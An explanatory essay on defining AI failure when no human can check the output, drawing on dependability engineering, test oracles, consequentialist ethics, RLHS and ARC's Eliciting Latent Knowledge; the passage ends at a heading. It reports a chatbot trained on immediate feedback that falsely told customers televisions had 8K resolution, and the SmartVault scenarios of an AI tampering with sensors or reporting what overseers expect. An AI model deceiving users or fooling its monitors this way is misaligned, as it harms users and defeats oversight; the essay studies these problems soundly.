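# What counts as an AI failure when no human can judge the output

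## Being wrong and being found wrong

Calling an AI system's output a failure means judging it against a standard. A translation may not mean what the original meant, a program may crash, or a bridge may be unable to carry its load. In everyday use a person can usually make the comparison, so treating "the user found it wrong" and "it was wrong" as the same thing does little harm. But AI systems now also produce work that the people responsible for it cannot check, and for that work the two have to be kept separate. If nobody can tell whether an output is good, human approval cannot be the standard, and another is needed. Philosophers, engineers and AI researchers have proposed several, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same output.

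To make sense of any of the candidates, we first need to distinguish the *standard of failure*, which is what makes an output a failure, from a *test*, which is a way of finding out whether it is one. The *evaluator*, the person or group who must decide whether an output is acceptable, has only tests to work with, and a test can be a poor guide to the standard.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to grade chess programs. Asking grandmasters to mark the moves would have worked for decades, but not by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won games. The standard had not changed, since a good move in 2000 was still one that helped to win. The grandmasters' marks were a test of whether moves met that standard, and the programs had become too good for the test to be reliable. Chess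 programs can still be graded by having them play one another and counting the wins, but most work has no equivalent measure.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a widely used vocabulary for failures in computer systems. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and the system delivers correct service when its behaviour towards its users implements that function. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

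Take a program that calculates drug doses. A programmer types in the wrong factor for converting pounds to kilograms, which is the fault. It lies dormant as long as every weight arrives in kilograms. Then a nurse enters a weight in pounds, and the program stores a wrong body weight, which is the error. If the dose of the drug in question does not depend on weight, the matter ends there, and many errors do end that way. If it does depend on weight, a wrong dose appears on the screen, and that is the failure. (Outside this scheme, and in most writing on AI, "error" simply means a mistake in the output.)

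The definition of failure doesn't require anyone to notice it. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by detectability, as well as by the severity of their consequences and other properties. A failure is "signaled" if a checking mechanism detects the loss of service and raises a warning, and "unsignaled" if the mechanism misses it. They define service as the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, which still allows for unnoticed failures, because a nurse, for example, can see the figure "40 mg" without realising that 40 is the wrong number.

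Avižienis and colleagues define correct service, and therefore failure, by the system's function rather than its written specification, which is only somebody's description of that function. A system can comply with every line of the specification and still fail its users, in which case the specification contained a fault. People may recognize such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. They therefore accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgment to identify.

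That leaves the function, which is what people intend the system to do, and people intend different things. Much of the testing literature assumes that each system has a single true set of expected results, even if nobody knows all of it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects this assumption as unreasonable, because building software is partly a social process and one engineer's or user's expectations may differ from another's. The paper then assumes agreement anyway so that it can address its own subject. For a dosing program, the disagreement could be serious. A manufacturer might intend doses that clinicians accept, while a patient intends to get better. A harmful dose that every clinician accepts is then correct service by the manufacturer's intention and a failure by the patient's. The engineering vocabulary is a good one, but it defines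 failure as a departure from the intended function, and people still have to specify what that function is.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced a version of the same difficulty more than forty years ago. In the usual procedure, as Patel and Hierons describe it, a tester chooses an input, works out what the program should return, runs the program and compares the two results. An *oracle* is whatever predicts the right result and makes the comparison. Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982) challenged the belief that an oracle is always available. She counted a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if obtaining one would take an impractical amount of effort.

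Weyuker described three types of program. The first is written to find an answer that nobody has. The second produces too much output for anyone to verify it all. With the third, the tester has misunderstood what the program is supposed to do, so the tester can serve as an oracle but gives wrong verdicts. This last type is the worst of the three because, to the people involved, it looks exactly like successful testing.

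Testers have found partial substitutes, and a small example shows their limits. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. Suppose a programmer forgets the exception for centuries and the function returns "true" for 1900. One common check requires every reported leap year to be divisible by 4, which 1900 is. Another runs the function twice on the same year and requires the same answer, and the function returns "true" both times. A third compares the function with a second program written for the same purpose, which exposes the mistake only if the second program does not contain it too. Each check can catch some wrong answers, but a wrong answer can pass all three.

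Large language models now write oracles or act as oracles by judging an output directly. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles, and in just over half of the studies the verdict is not based on any specification. They complain that researchers label these oracles by how they produce a verdict ("LLM as a judge") and rarely ask what gives the verdict its authority, meaning what one would cite to defend it. An oracle might rely on a written requirement, an earlier version of the program, a person's criteria or only the model's own knowledge.

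Authority in this sense is not quite the standard. The rule of the calendar determines whether a verdict about 1900 is right or wrong. Someone might defend the verdict by pointing to what a model learned in training, but the model could have learned the rule badly. Mughal and Bilal allow for something like this when they note that a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested rival program.

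Quantum computing is one case where testers must define correctness before they can test for it. The output of a quantum program can be a quantum state, and two states that differ only in a property called phase can give identical results under the most common kind of measurement. No measurement can determine whether phase should count towards correctness. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether it does, and justify that their oracle, the check that decides whether an output passes, implements the intended notion of correctness. A test that can't detect phase will pass wrong programs if phase counts, and a test that detects it will reject right ones if phase doesn't count.

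### Three senses of "no human can judge"

The claim that no human can judge an AI's output can mean quite different things. The online essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual division of tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Fewer categories than the essay's nine are enough here.

Sometimes a competent judge exists, but checking costs too much. *benchmarking real work* discusses this problem in tests of AI systems that write software. A good way to grade an AI's change to a program is to ask the program's maintainers whether they would accept it, but this takes their time. The essay suggests keeping the total cost of grading a task, over the task's lifetime, near the cost of having a human do the task once. If each grade costs about 5% of that, the budget covers some 20 grades. It doesn't cover a twenty-first output,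 even though that output is no harder to judge. Some checking costs even more. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and that some answers take much longer to verify than to propose. In such cases, checking everything an AI produces would use up all the labour the AI was meant to save.

In other cases, checking the output takes instruments or years that the evaluator does not have. Manheim describes an AI that finds cancer on a scan where no human can see any. Radiologists wrote the answer key, so the AI's correct finding is scored as a mistake. No one could confirm the finding on the day of the scan, however much they spent, but a year later the patient might have a tumour that any doctor could diagnose. Someone could then settle the matter by matching the old scans to the new diagnoses,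 though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother.

Sometimes no known procedure would settle whether an output is wrong. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do safety research on their own successors. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Ten papers supporting that estimate would be strong evidence if they were independent, but much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same unproven picture of how such systems behave, and the reviewers may not know about the overlap. Researchers cannot safely put the new AI in a position to do serious damage and watch what happens. Even if they did, one outcome would hardly show whether a stated risk of 2% should have been 20%. Bowkis and colleagues add that future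 arguments for an AI's safety might use concepts that humans cannot follow.

These boundaries move, because a better scanner or a new statistical method can turn a question that nobody could settle into one that is only expensive to settle. Whether people can read an output doesn't matter much by itself, since a machine could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no mathematician could follow. An *unrecognized failure* is an output that fails by the chosen standard but that no evaluator has identified as failing. It is an *unrecognizable failure* if no available human evaluator could identify it as failing, even with care. High cost alone produces only unrecognized failures, which more money would expose. Failures are unrecognizable, at least for now, when the instruments or procedures needed to identify them don't exist, or when not enough years have passed.

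### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI researchers often approach this by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, a distinction that Bowkis and colleagues take from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy* task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The two are ends of a spectrum.

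A task can be fuzzy and still easy to judge. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can say whether a given photograph shows one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out the fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, on which human judgment is "systematically flawed". Crisp tasks aren't always easy to check either. In Wei's example, the sum of two 900-digit numbers has exactly one right answer, but checking it takes about as much work as doing the sum again.

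According to *benchmarking real work*, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been met. More reviewers, better instruments and more patience can solve the second problem but not the first, because when the goal is unclear the reviewers have no standard to judge the output against. Calling a judgment "systematically flawed" assumes such a standard, and on many fuzzy tasks nobody has stated one.

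### The hospital case

An invented example lets us compare the candidate standards on the same facts. A hospital lets an AI system set drug doses for 10,000 patients a year, and clinicians review and approve every dose. After the system arrives, the share of these patients who die rises from 10.0% to 10.3%, or from 1,000 deaths a year to 1,030. The doses cause the thirty additional deaths, but nobody at the hospital ever makes the connection, because the rise is small enough to pass for ordinary variation between years. The thirty deaths are *untraced harm*, which is harm that nobody ever connects to the error that caused it, whether or not anyone notices the harm itself.

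Manheim worries about the reverse situation, in which an AI prescribes better than the doctors and they reject its advice as bad. In both situations the doctors' approval is the only test in use, and it points the wrong way. To say so, however, is to rely on some standard other than their approval. There are four main candidates, and each will have to give its verdict on the hospital's doses:

- Judged by eventual consequences, an output fails if what comes of it is worse than what would have come of an acceptable alternative.
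- Judged by idealized judgment, it fails if a human with more facts, time, help and freedom from manipulation than any real evaluator has would reject it.
- Judged by expert consensus, it fails if the recognized specialists of the day agree that it is wrong.
- Judged by a formal specification, it fails if it violates a requirement that someone has written precisely enough for a machine to check.

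## Judging an output by its eventual consequences

A wrong dose matters because of what it does to the patient, so an obvious way to define failure is by an output's consequences. This standard compares those consequences with what would have happened under an alternative, and its definition doesn't include an evaluator. If thirty patients die of their doses, the clinicians' approval doesn't change that outcome, which makes the standard attractive for work that nobody can check.

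### What the comparison needs

The alternative has to be part of the definition. Hajek points out in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* that a person performs only one of the available actions, so only that action has consequences. That action trivially has both the best and the worst consequences. A claim about the best consequences must therefore be about what the other actions would have led to.

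So somebody has to choose a *baseline*, a course of events that didn't happen, to compare the outcome with. At the hospital the natural choice is the clinicians' own dosing, with 1,000 deaths a year, and the AI system does worse than that by thirty deaths. But suppose the hospital was about to lose its specialists, and 1,100 patients a year would have died without the AI. The same doses would then be a success. Or suppose the best achievable dosing would bring deaths down to 950. By that baseline the clinicians' dosing was also a failure.

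The comparison also needs a time horizon. A week after the first doses, perhaps nobody has died from them yet. A treatment can raise deaths in its first year but lower the total over ten years, so the verdict depends on when the counting stops.

Finally, judging an output by its consequences requires a way to value outcomes. Suppose the AI's doses also spare several thousand patients severe pain. Someone has to decide how much pain relief would make up for thirty deaths, if any amount could. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman lets the meaning of "best" depend on the moral theory. One theory ranks acts by the good they bring about, another by whether they follow a rule that would do good if people generally followed it, and another by how well they respect people's rights. No one can work out from the hospital's records which ranking to use.

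This definition therefore still depends on human judgment, but the judgment is easier. A patient who knows no pharmacology can say how much pain she would accept to lower her risk of dying, even though she can't say whether 40 mg is the right dose.

### Consequences and discovery

"Time will tell" can mean that an output's consequences will eventually be good or bad, or that someone will eventually find out which. The outcome standard uses the first meaning, so it counts the deaths at the hospital whether or not any records of them survive. If an output failed only when someone discovered the failure, the hospital could turn its failures into successes by destroying its records.

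People also sometimes discover an error that had no consequences. A pharmacist might notice a tenfold overdose on a chart after the patient has gone home without taking the drug. In the engineering vocabulary, the wrong figure was already a failure, but a standard based only on outcomes would not count it as one.

Waiting to see an output's consequences is not always a good way to judge it. Hospitals leave many outcomes unrecorded, a death can have several possible causes, and an AI could fake the record by tampering with sensors.

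### Jackson's three drugs

The best-known problem for the outcome standard comes from an example in a 1991 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes the example in full. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

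We value a complete cure at 100, a partial cure at 80 and death at 0, and for simplicity we assume the partial cure is certain. To find a drug's *expected value*, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. For drug B, that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
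| B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

*Moral Decision Guides* notes that virtually everyone agrees a conscientious Jill would choose the safe drug, A. But one of the other two drugs is a cure worth 100, so A is certain to fall 20 short of the best available outcome. If falling short of that outcome makes a prescription a failure, Jill fails every time. A colleague who tosses a coin between B and C fails only half the time, but she kills half of her patients. Training an AI to pass as often as possible by this standard would therefore train it to pick B or C at random.

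Drug A has the highest expected value as long as a partial cure is worth more than 50, so the exact figures matter little. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigns 75 to the sure treatment, +100 to a cure and −100 to death, and calls these values arbitrary. With them, the safe option has an expected value of 75, compared with 0 for a treatment that could either cure or kill.

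The demanding baseline is part of the problem. If the stated alternative is drug A itself, Jill passes. But luck still counts for too much, because her colleague also passes whenever she happens to pick the cure. Scoring how good each outcome was, instead of just pass or fail, and averaging over many patients helps. Jill's patients then average 80 and her colleague's about 50. The average doesn't help with a decision that someone makes once and cannot undo.

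The example hasn't persuaded everyone. Mason reports that Feldman considered a case with the same structure and insisted that the doctor ought to give whichever drug is in fact best. Mason thinks that people use "right" for different purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug cures, she may say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B, because she wants to do better next time. John may say that she did the right thing in prescribing A, because he wants a doctor who acts sensibly on what she knows. Mason concludes that moral rightness depends on John's kind of assessment, though she doesn't think the example alone proves it.

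### Expected value, and whose evidence counts

The usual solution is to judge an output by its expected value, so that it fails if the evidence available at the time gave it a lower expected value than the stated alternative. By this test Jill passes, and her colleague fails even when the patient recovers.

Feldman objects that expected value is even harder to know than actual value. To work out the actual value of each option, a doctor would need to know all her options, all their consequences until the end of time and what those consequences are worth. To work out expected value, she would also need the value and probability of every *possible* outcome. Even listing the options would be hopeless, since Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs in the United States, before counting doses and combinations. This objection is serious for anyone who adopts expected value because doctors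 can calculate it, but less so for expected value as a standard of failure, since a standard can be correct and still be hard to apply. Still, replacing actual value with expected value does little to help an evaluator who already couldn't judge the output.

The repair also requires a choice about whose evidence to use. Zimmerman changes Jackson's example so that one drug is in fact best for John, Jill believes a second is best, and the evidence available to her favours a third. Mason adds that one could use either a person's actual beliefs, probabilities and values or those that would be reasonable in that person's position. Mason prefers what a reasonable person would think, without requiring perfect rationality.

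Suppose an AI chooses the drug and has found a pattern in John's blood tests that makes B 95% likely to be the cure. Drug B then has an expected value of 95 on the AI's evidence, which beats the safe drug. It is still worth 50 on Jill's evidence, and prescribing it is reckless. If we judge the AI by her evidence, it fails whenever it relies on something important that she doesn't know, and the standard becomes nearly the same as careful human approval. If we judge it by its own evidence, a system with misleading data can pass even when its patients die, and no human can check whether it weighed the data properly.

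One way out is an overseer who knows everything the AI knows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality*, tries to define what it would mean for one question-answering system to be better informed than another computation. It can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even a true piece of information can move an estimate the wrong way. (A doctor who learns that a patient has never smoked will think lung cancer less likely, and the patient may have it anyway.) So Christiano defines it from the point of view of some third party. Write 𝔼¹ for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for the AI's and 𝔼 for the third party's. The overseer *dominates* the AI if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

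𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The condition is that a third party who hears both estimates would go with the overseer's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that B is the cure at 50% and the AI puts it at 95%. Someone who hears both figures should stay at 50% only if they are confident that the overseer has already taken into account whatever the AI noticed. Jill doesn't meet the condition, because she never saw the pattern in the blood tests.

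Ideally the overseer would be better informed. Christiano considers that unachievable, so he requires only that we *believe* the overseer is better informed. He argues that people work on AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the grounds for that expectation solves the problem that motivated them, even though something bad may still happen. He likewise substitutes expected utility for actual utility when he bounds the total loss from many small decisions, because nobody can compute the true differences in utility between them.

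This seems a reasonable basis for deciding whether to use a system, since people can only act on what they have reason to believe. It is less convincing as an account of failure, because nobody at the hospital expects the doses to do harm, yet thirty patients a year die of them. Christiano also accepts that the answer depends on whose beliefs one starts from. A company's engineers may believe their AI serves its users reasonably well, and users with different beliefs may disagree.

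### When a bad outcome is evidence

If a decision is good or bad on the evidence available at the time, a judge who already has all of that evidence should ignore how things turned out. People find it difficult to ignore the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and at −0.05 when the man died.

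Each student saw both versions, placed far apart in the list. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, successes scored 0.70 higher on average. The students rated the success higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. The effect also appeared when the patient made the decision, so a suspicion that doctors know more than they reveal can't explain all of it.

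This was the first of Baron and Hershey's five studies. The participants they asked thought that they should not take outcomes into account, but did so anyway. Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants and a preregistered plan, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

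Outcomes can still be useful evidence when evaluators judge an AI. The students knew every probability that the physician knew, but Baron and Hershey say that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, because a bad result then suggests that the decision-maker had reason to expect it. They add that this applies especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Outcomes are also informative over a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveals how many are red. An AI that sets 10,000 doses on grounds its evaluators can't follow meets both conditions. One death is weak evidence about the dosing, but the number of deaths over several years may be the best evidence available.

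### Training on hindsight

Outcomes usually arrive too late to use in training. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly, and people usually rate them straight away. A rating of advice is then partly a prediction of how well the advice will work out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

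Their main setting was an online shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, and a customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, had to ask the chatbot about them. Liang and colleagues scored the result with a simple measure of what they call true utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a product that does meet it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,600 when a suitable set was available for $1,000 scores 0.625.

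The training feedback came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which took the place of a human customer, made the purchase and judged the service. In one condition it gave its judgment straight after the conversation, and in the other it first received some information about how the purchase had turned out.

When trained on immediate feedback, the smaller chatbot (Llama-2-7B) learned to please its customers and mislead them. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

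Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return what they bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
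| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most relevant to using human approval as a standard. Before they knew the outcome, people were about as satisfied with a chatbot that helped them as with one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Their explanation is that the simulator is never shown what the chatbot told the customer. The simulator can make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by exaggerating, so it has nothing to gain from doing so.

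That removes an incentive to deceive, but it doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has. In the shop, the right answer was always known because the experimenters had written the product descriptions. A hospital simulator trained on the same medical records as the dosing AI might well share its mistake and show the patients recovering. Evaluators with simulated hindsight would then approve the doses with more confidence than before. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages and complicated causes.

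### Cluelessness

The shopping experiment followed each customer through one purchase, but consequences go on indefinitely. Feldman imagines a doctor who prescribes aspirin. The patient loses the bottle, takes a different painkiller and has an upset stomach that night. By morning he feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. If the prescription is judged by all its consequences, however distant, it may have been one of the worst in history.

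James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) turns cases like this into a general objection. Ordinary acts affect which people are later born, and those effects spread through every later generation, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If an act's value depends on the total, we have almost no idea which acts are better than others. The same applies to outputs, since one of the thirty patients who died at the hospital might have had a descendant who started a war.

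A defender of the outcome standard can reply that this is a problem about what we can know, and that one course of events may still be better than the other even if nobody can tell which. This reply is consistent, but no evaluator could use the standard, even as a rough guide.

A better reply appeals to expected value. Nobody has any reason to think that prescribing aspirin is more likely to produce a dictator than a great benefactor, or that it is more likely to produce a dictator than prescribing something else would be. The remote possibilities therefore cancel out, and the foreseeable effects determine which choice is better. Lenman doubted that ignorance alone justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves's "Cluelessness" (2016) accepts that they cancel out in cases like the aspirin, but identifies a harder kind of case, called complex cluelessness, in which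 there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

The hospital has problems of both kinds. The good and bad effects of its patients' unknown descendants plausibly cancel out. But the clinicians' approval may also encourage other hospitals to adopt the system sooner. That could save many lives if later versions are better, or lead to many deaths if doctors lose the ability to set doses without it. There are systematic reasons to expect each of these effects, so we can't dismiss them as equally likely, and it's hard to say which is larger.

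Another option is to give later consequences less weight. Liang and colleagues do this in their theoretical analysis, where each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the step before. If they stop counting after N steps, their estimate of the difference between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest values that a single step can have. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 50 steps causes an error of at most 0.05, out of a possible total of 10. With γ = 0.999 the error could be as large as 950 out of 1,000. The smaller γ makes the distant future manageable by making it nearly worthless, since a death 51 steps ahead then counts for less than half a percent of a death today. That may be acceptable for a television, but for deaths it is a moral decision and should be defended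 as one. For most practical purposes it seems more honest to name a limited outcome, such as deaths within a year of treatment, and to admit that the standard leaves out everything later.

### The verdict on the hospital's doses

If the baseline is the clinicians' own dosing and the measure is deaths over one year, the AI's dosing fails because it leads to thirty more deaths. It fails even though the clinicians approve of it and nobody ever connects the deaths to the doses.

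The total doesn't show how many individual doses fail. The AI might be killing thirty patients whom the clinicians would have saved and saving none whom they would have lost, or it might be killing 130 and saving 100. To judge each dose, we would need to know what would have happened to that patient under the other dose, and we can't learn that from the hospital's death rate.

Judged by expected value, whether the doses were a failure depends on whose evidence is used. The clinicians had no reason to expect extra deaths when they approved the doses, so the doses were acceptable on their evidence. If the AI's data contained enough to show that its doses were more dangerous, they were a failure on the AI's evidence. If nobody had evidence of the danger, the doses weren't a failure by this version of the standard, even though the same thirty patients died. Comparing actual outcomes makes the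 dosing a failure in all of these cases, but nobody at the hospital can make that comparison.

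## Judging facts by what a fully informed human would conclude

The clinicians at the hospital approve harmful doses because they don't know something that would presumably make them object. Idealized judgment therefore uses as its standard the verdict a human would reach if fully informed. On a question of fact, such as whether a dose will kill a patient, the idealized human only has to get the answer right. Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition apply a similar idea to values, where it is less clear that there is a right answer.

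### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) work through a toy example. A diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI does it. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and judge which ones look good. Engineers train a second model to imitate those judgments, and the AI then searches for actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

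This works for simple actions that the owner can follow. But the search also covers action sequences far too complicated for anyone to follow, and it selects them only by how the video looks. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too.

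Christiano and colleagues would rather question the predictor. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has swapped in a fake. It could hardly do this unless its calculations represented the swap. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the swap (the quotation marks are theirs). They call such information latent knowledge. To extract this knowledge, engineers add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when people are not sure.

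### Two reporters with the same score

This kind of training could produce two very different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

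The *direct translator* finds the diamond's position in the predictor's variables and reports which of the human's options matches it. The *human simulator* reports what a person would infer from the video and the actions alone, even if that inference is wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compare their answers in two situations that look identical on camera:

| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is it still there? | Direct translator: is it still there? |
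| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays on the pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | Yes | No |

People can't give the hacked camera example the right label for training, because they would label it "yes" themselves. On every case that people label correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, so they score the same. When people label a case incorrectly, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores higher than the direct translator. Even a system that could learn the honest answers from 10,000 examples would need labels with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

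The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it also found a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One idea is that training could penalize sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room, and does it faster on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports the theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe, although the tenth attempt is almost the same as the ninth. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, so that adding the word "not" barely changes what is stored but describes a very different world. The direct translator's answers would then change suddenly too, and it would also be penalized.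 In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method can work even in the worst case.

### Why the direct translator's answer is the right one

The example assumes that "no" is the correct answer when the thief has taken the diamond. The owner, looking at the video, would approve of "yes" and mark "no" as a mistake, so human approval can't be what makes "no" correct. Anyone who prefers the direct translator has therefore accepted a standard beyond the evaluator's approval.

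In the report's formal statement of the problem, a model fails if it gives one answer while unambiguously "knowing" that another is better. This is closer to a standard of honesty than of truth. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owner, the reporter can say that the diamond is safe and still pass.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of this kind of knowledge, but they offer some signs of it. The question should concern something concrete with observable effects, the two answers should be very different, and some feature of the model's calculations should track the thing in question and help the model to predict well. Until somebody finds a formal definition, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". The human here is a researcher considering an invented case in which all the facts are given, so this standard differs from the approval of the owner, who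 has only the video.

The other appendix limits the project to "narrow" elicitation, meaning questions that already make sense to the human. The right answer to such a question "would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". This is a simple form of idealized judgment, and it works well for questions like whether a diamond is missing.

This standard works less well when the evaluator's concepts are mistaken. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI's model of the world contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want the AI to say yes, because something real causes the pattern that people explain by miasma, but to say no if a terrorist had poisoned the guests. They treat the miasma question as a border case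 and wouldn't base a counterexample on it. Still, a human who fully understood what happened at the party would say that miasma doesn't exist. An idealized judge could correct only the evaluator's factual mistakes or correct the concepts as well, and the verdict may depend on which.

### How informed is "fully informed"?

Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to improve the people who label the training data. Each improvement makes the judge more idealized, so the counterexamples they give show how idealized the judge would have to be.

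A person who has tampered with the camera could label the video. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could find. The person exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of only three others and sees nothing wrong. The person's label will be correct, while the observer's would be wrong. But a reporter could do equally well in training by imitating an observer who checks all 100, and it would then miss an attack that relies on physics no human has learned.

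AI assistants could teach people that physics, in a much faster version of ordinary science. But Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model that can explain its predictions could take far more resources to train than one that only makes them. They give the example of a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, which might be much easier to train than a system that can explain *why* a protein folds as it does. People who rely on explanations might never catch up with the predictor.

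People could instead adopt whatever picture of the world makes the best predictions, however strange it is. In the worst case, nothing in that picture corresponds to a diamond. The judge could then predict the video perfectly and still not know how to answer the question.

More evidence doesn't always help either. Christiano has described a case of tampering that no sensor could reveal. The AI secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. The machines can also imitate the results of almost any experiment. If someone breaks an egg, they produce the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. Asking what an extra sensor would have shown doesn't help, because the AI might have found and tampered with that sensor too.

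If "fully informed" means having every measurement that anyone could make, the judge in this case will wrongly say that the diamond is safe. To get the right verdict, we would have to tell the judge what the machines did. But a judge who has been told every relevant fact adds nothing to a question of fact, since the diamond's absence already makes "the diamond is safe" wrong.

A more useful reading gives the judge all the information in the AI's own calculations, in terms a human can understand. An output then fails if a human who had learned everything the AI had learned would reject it. Like the better-informed overseer in Christiano's work on universality, this judge would share any error that comes from the AI's data. This reading also requires a way to work out what such a human would conclude, and Christiano and others have proposed two procedures.

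### Humans consulting copies of themselves

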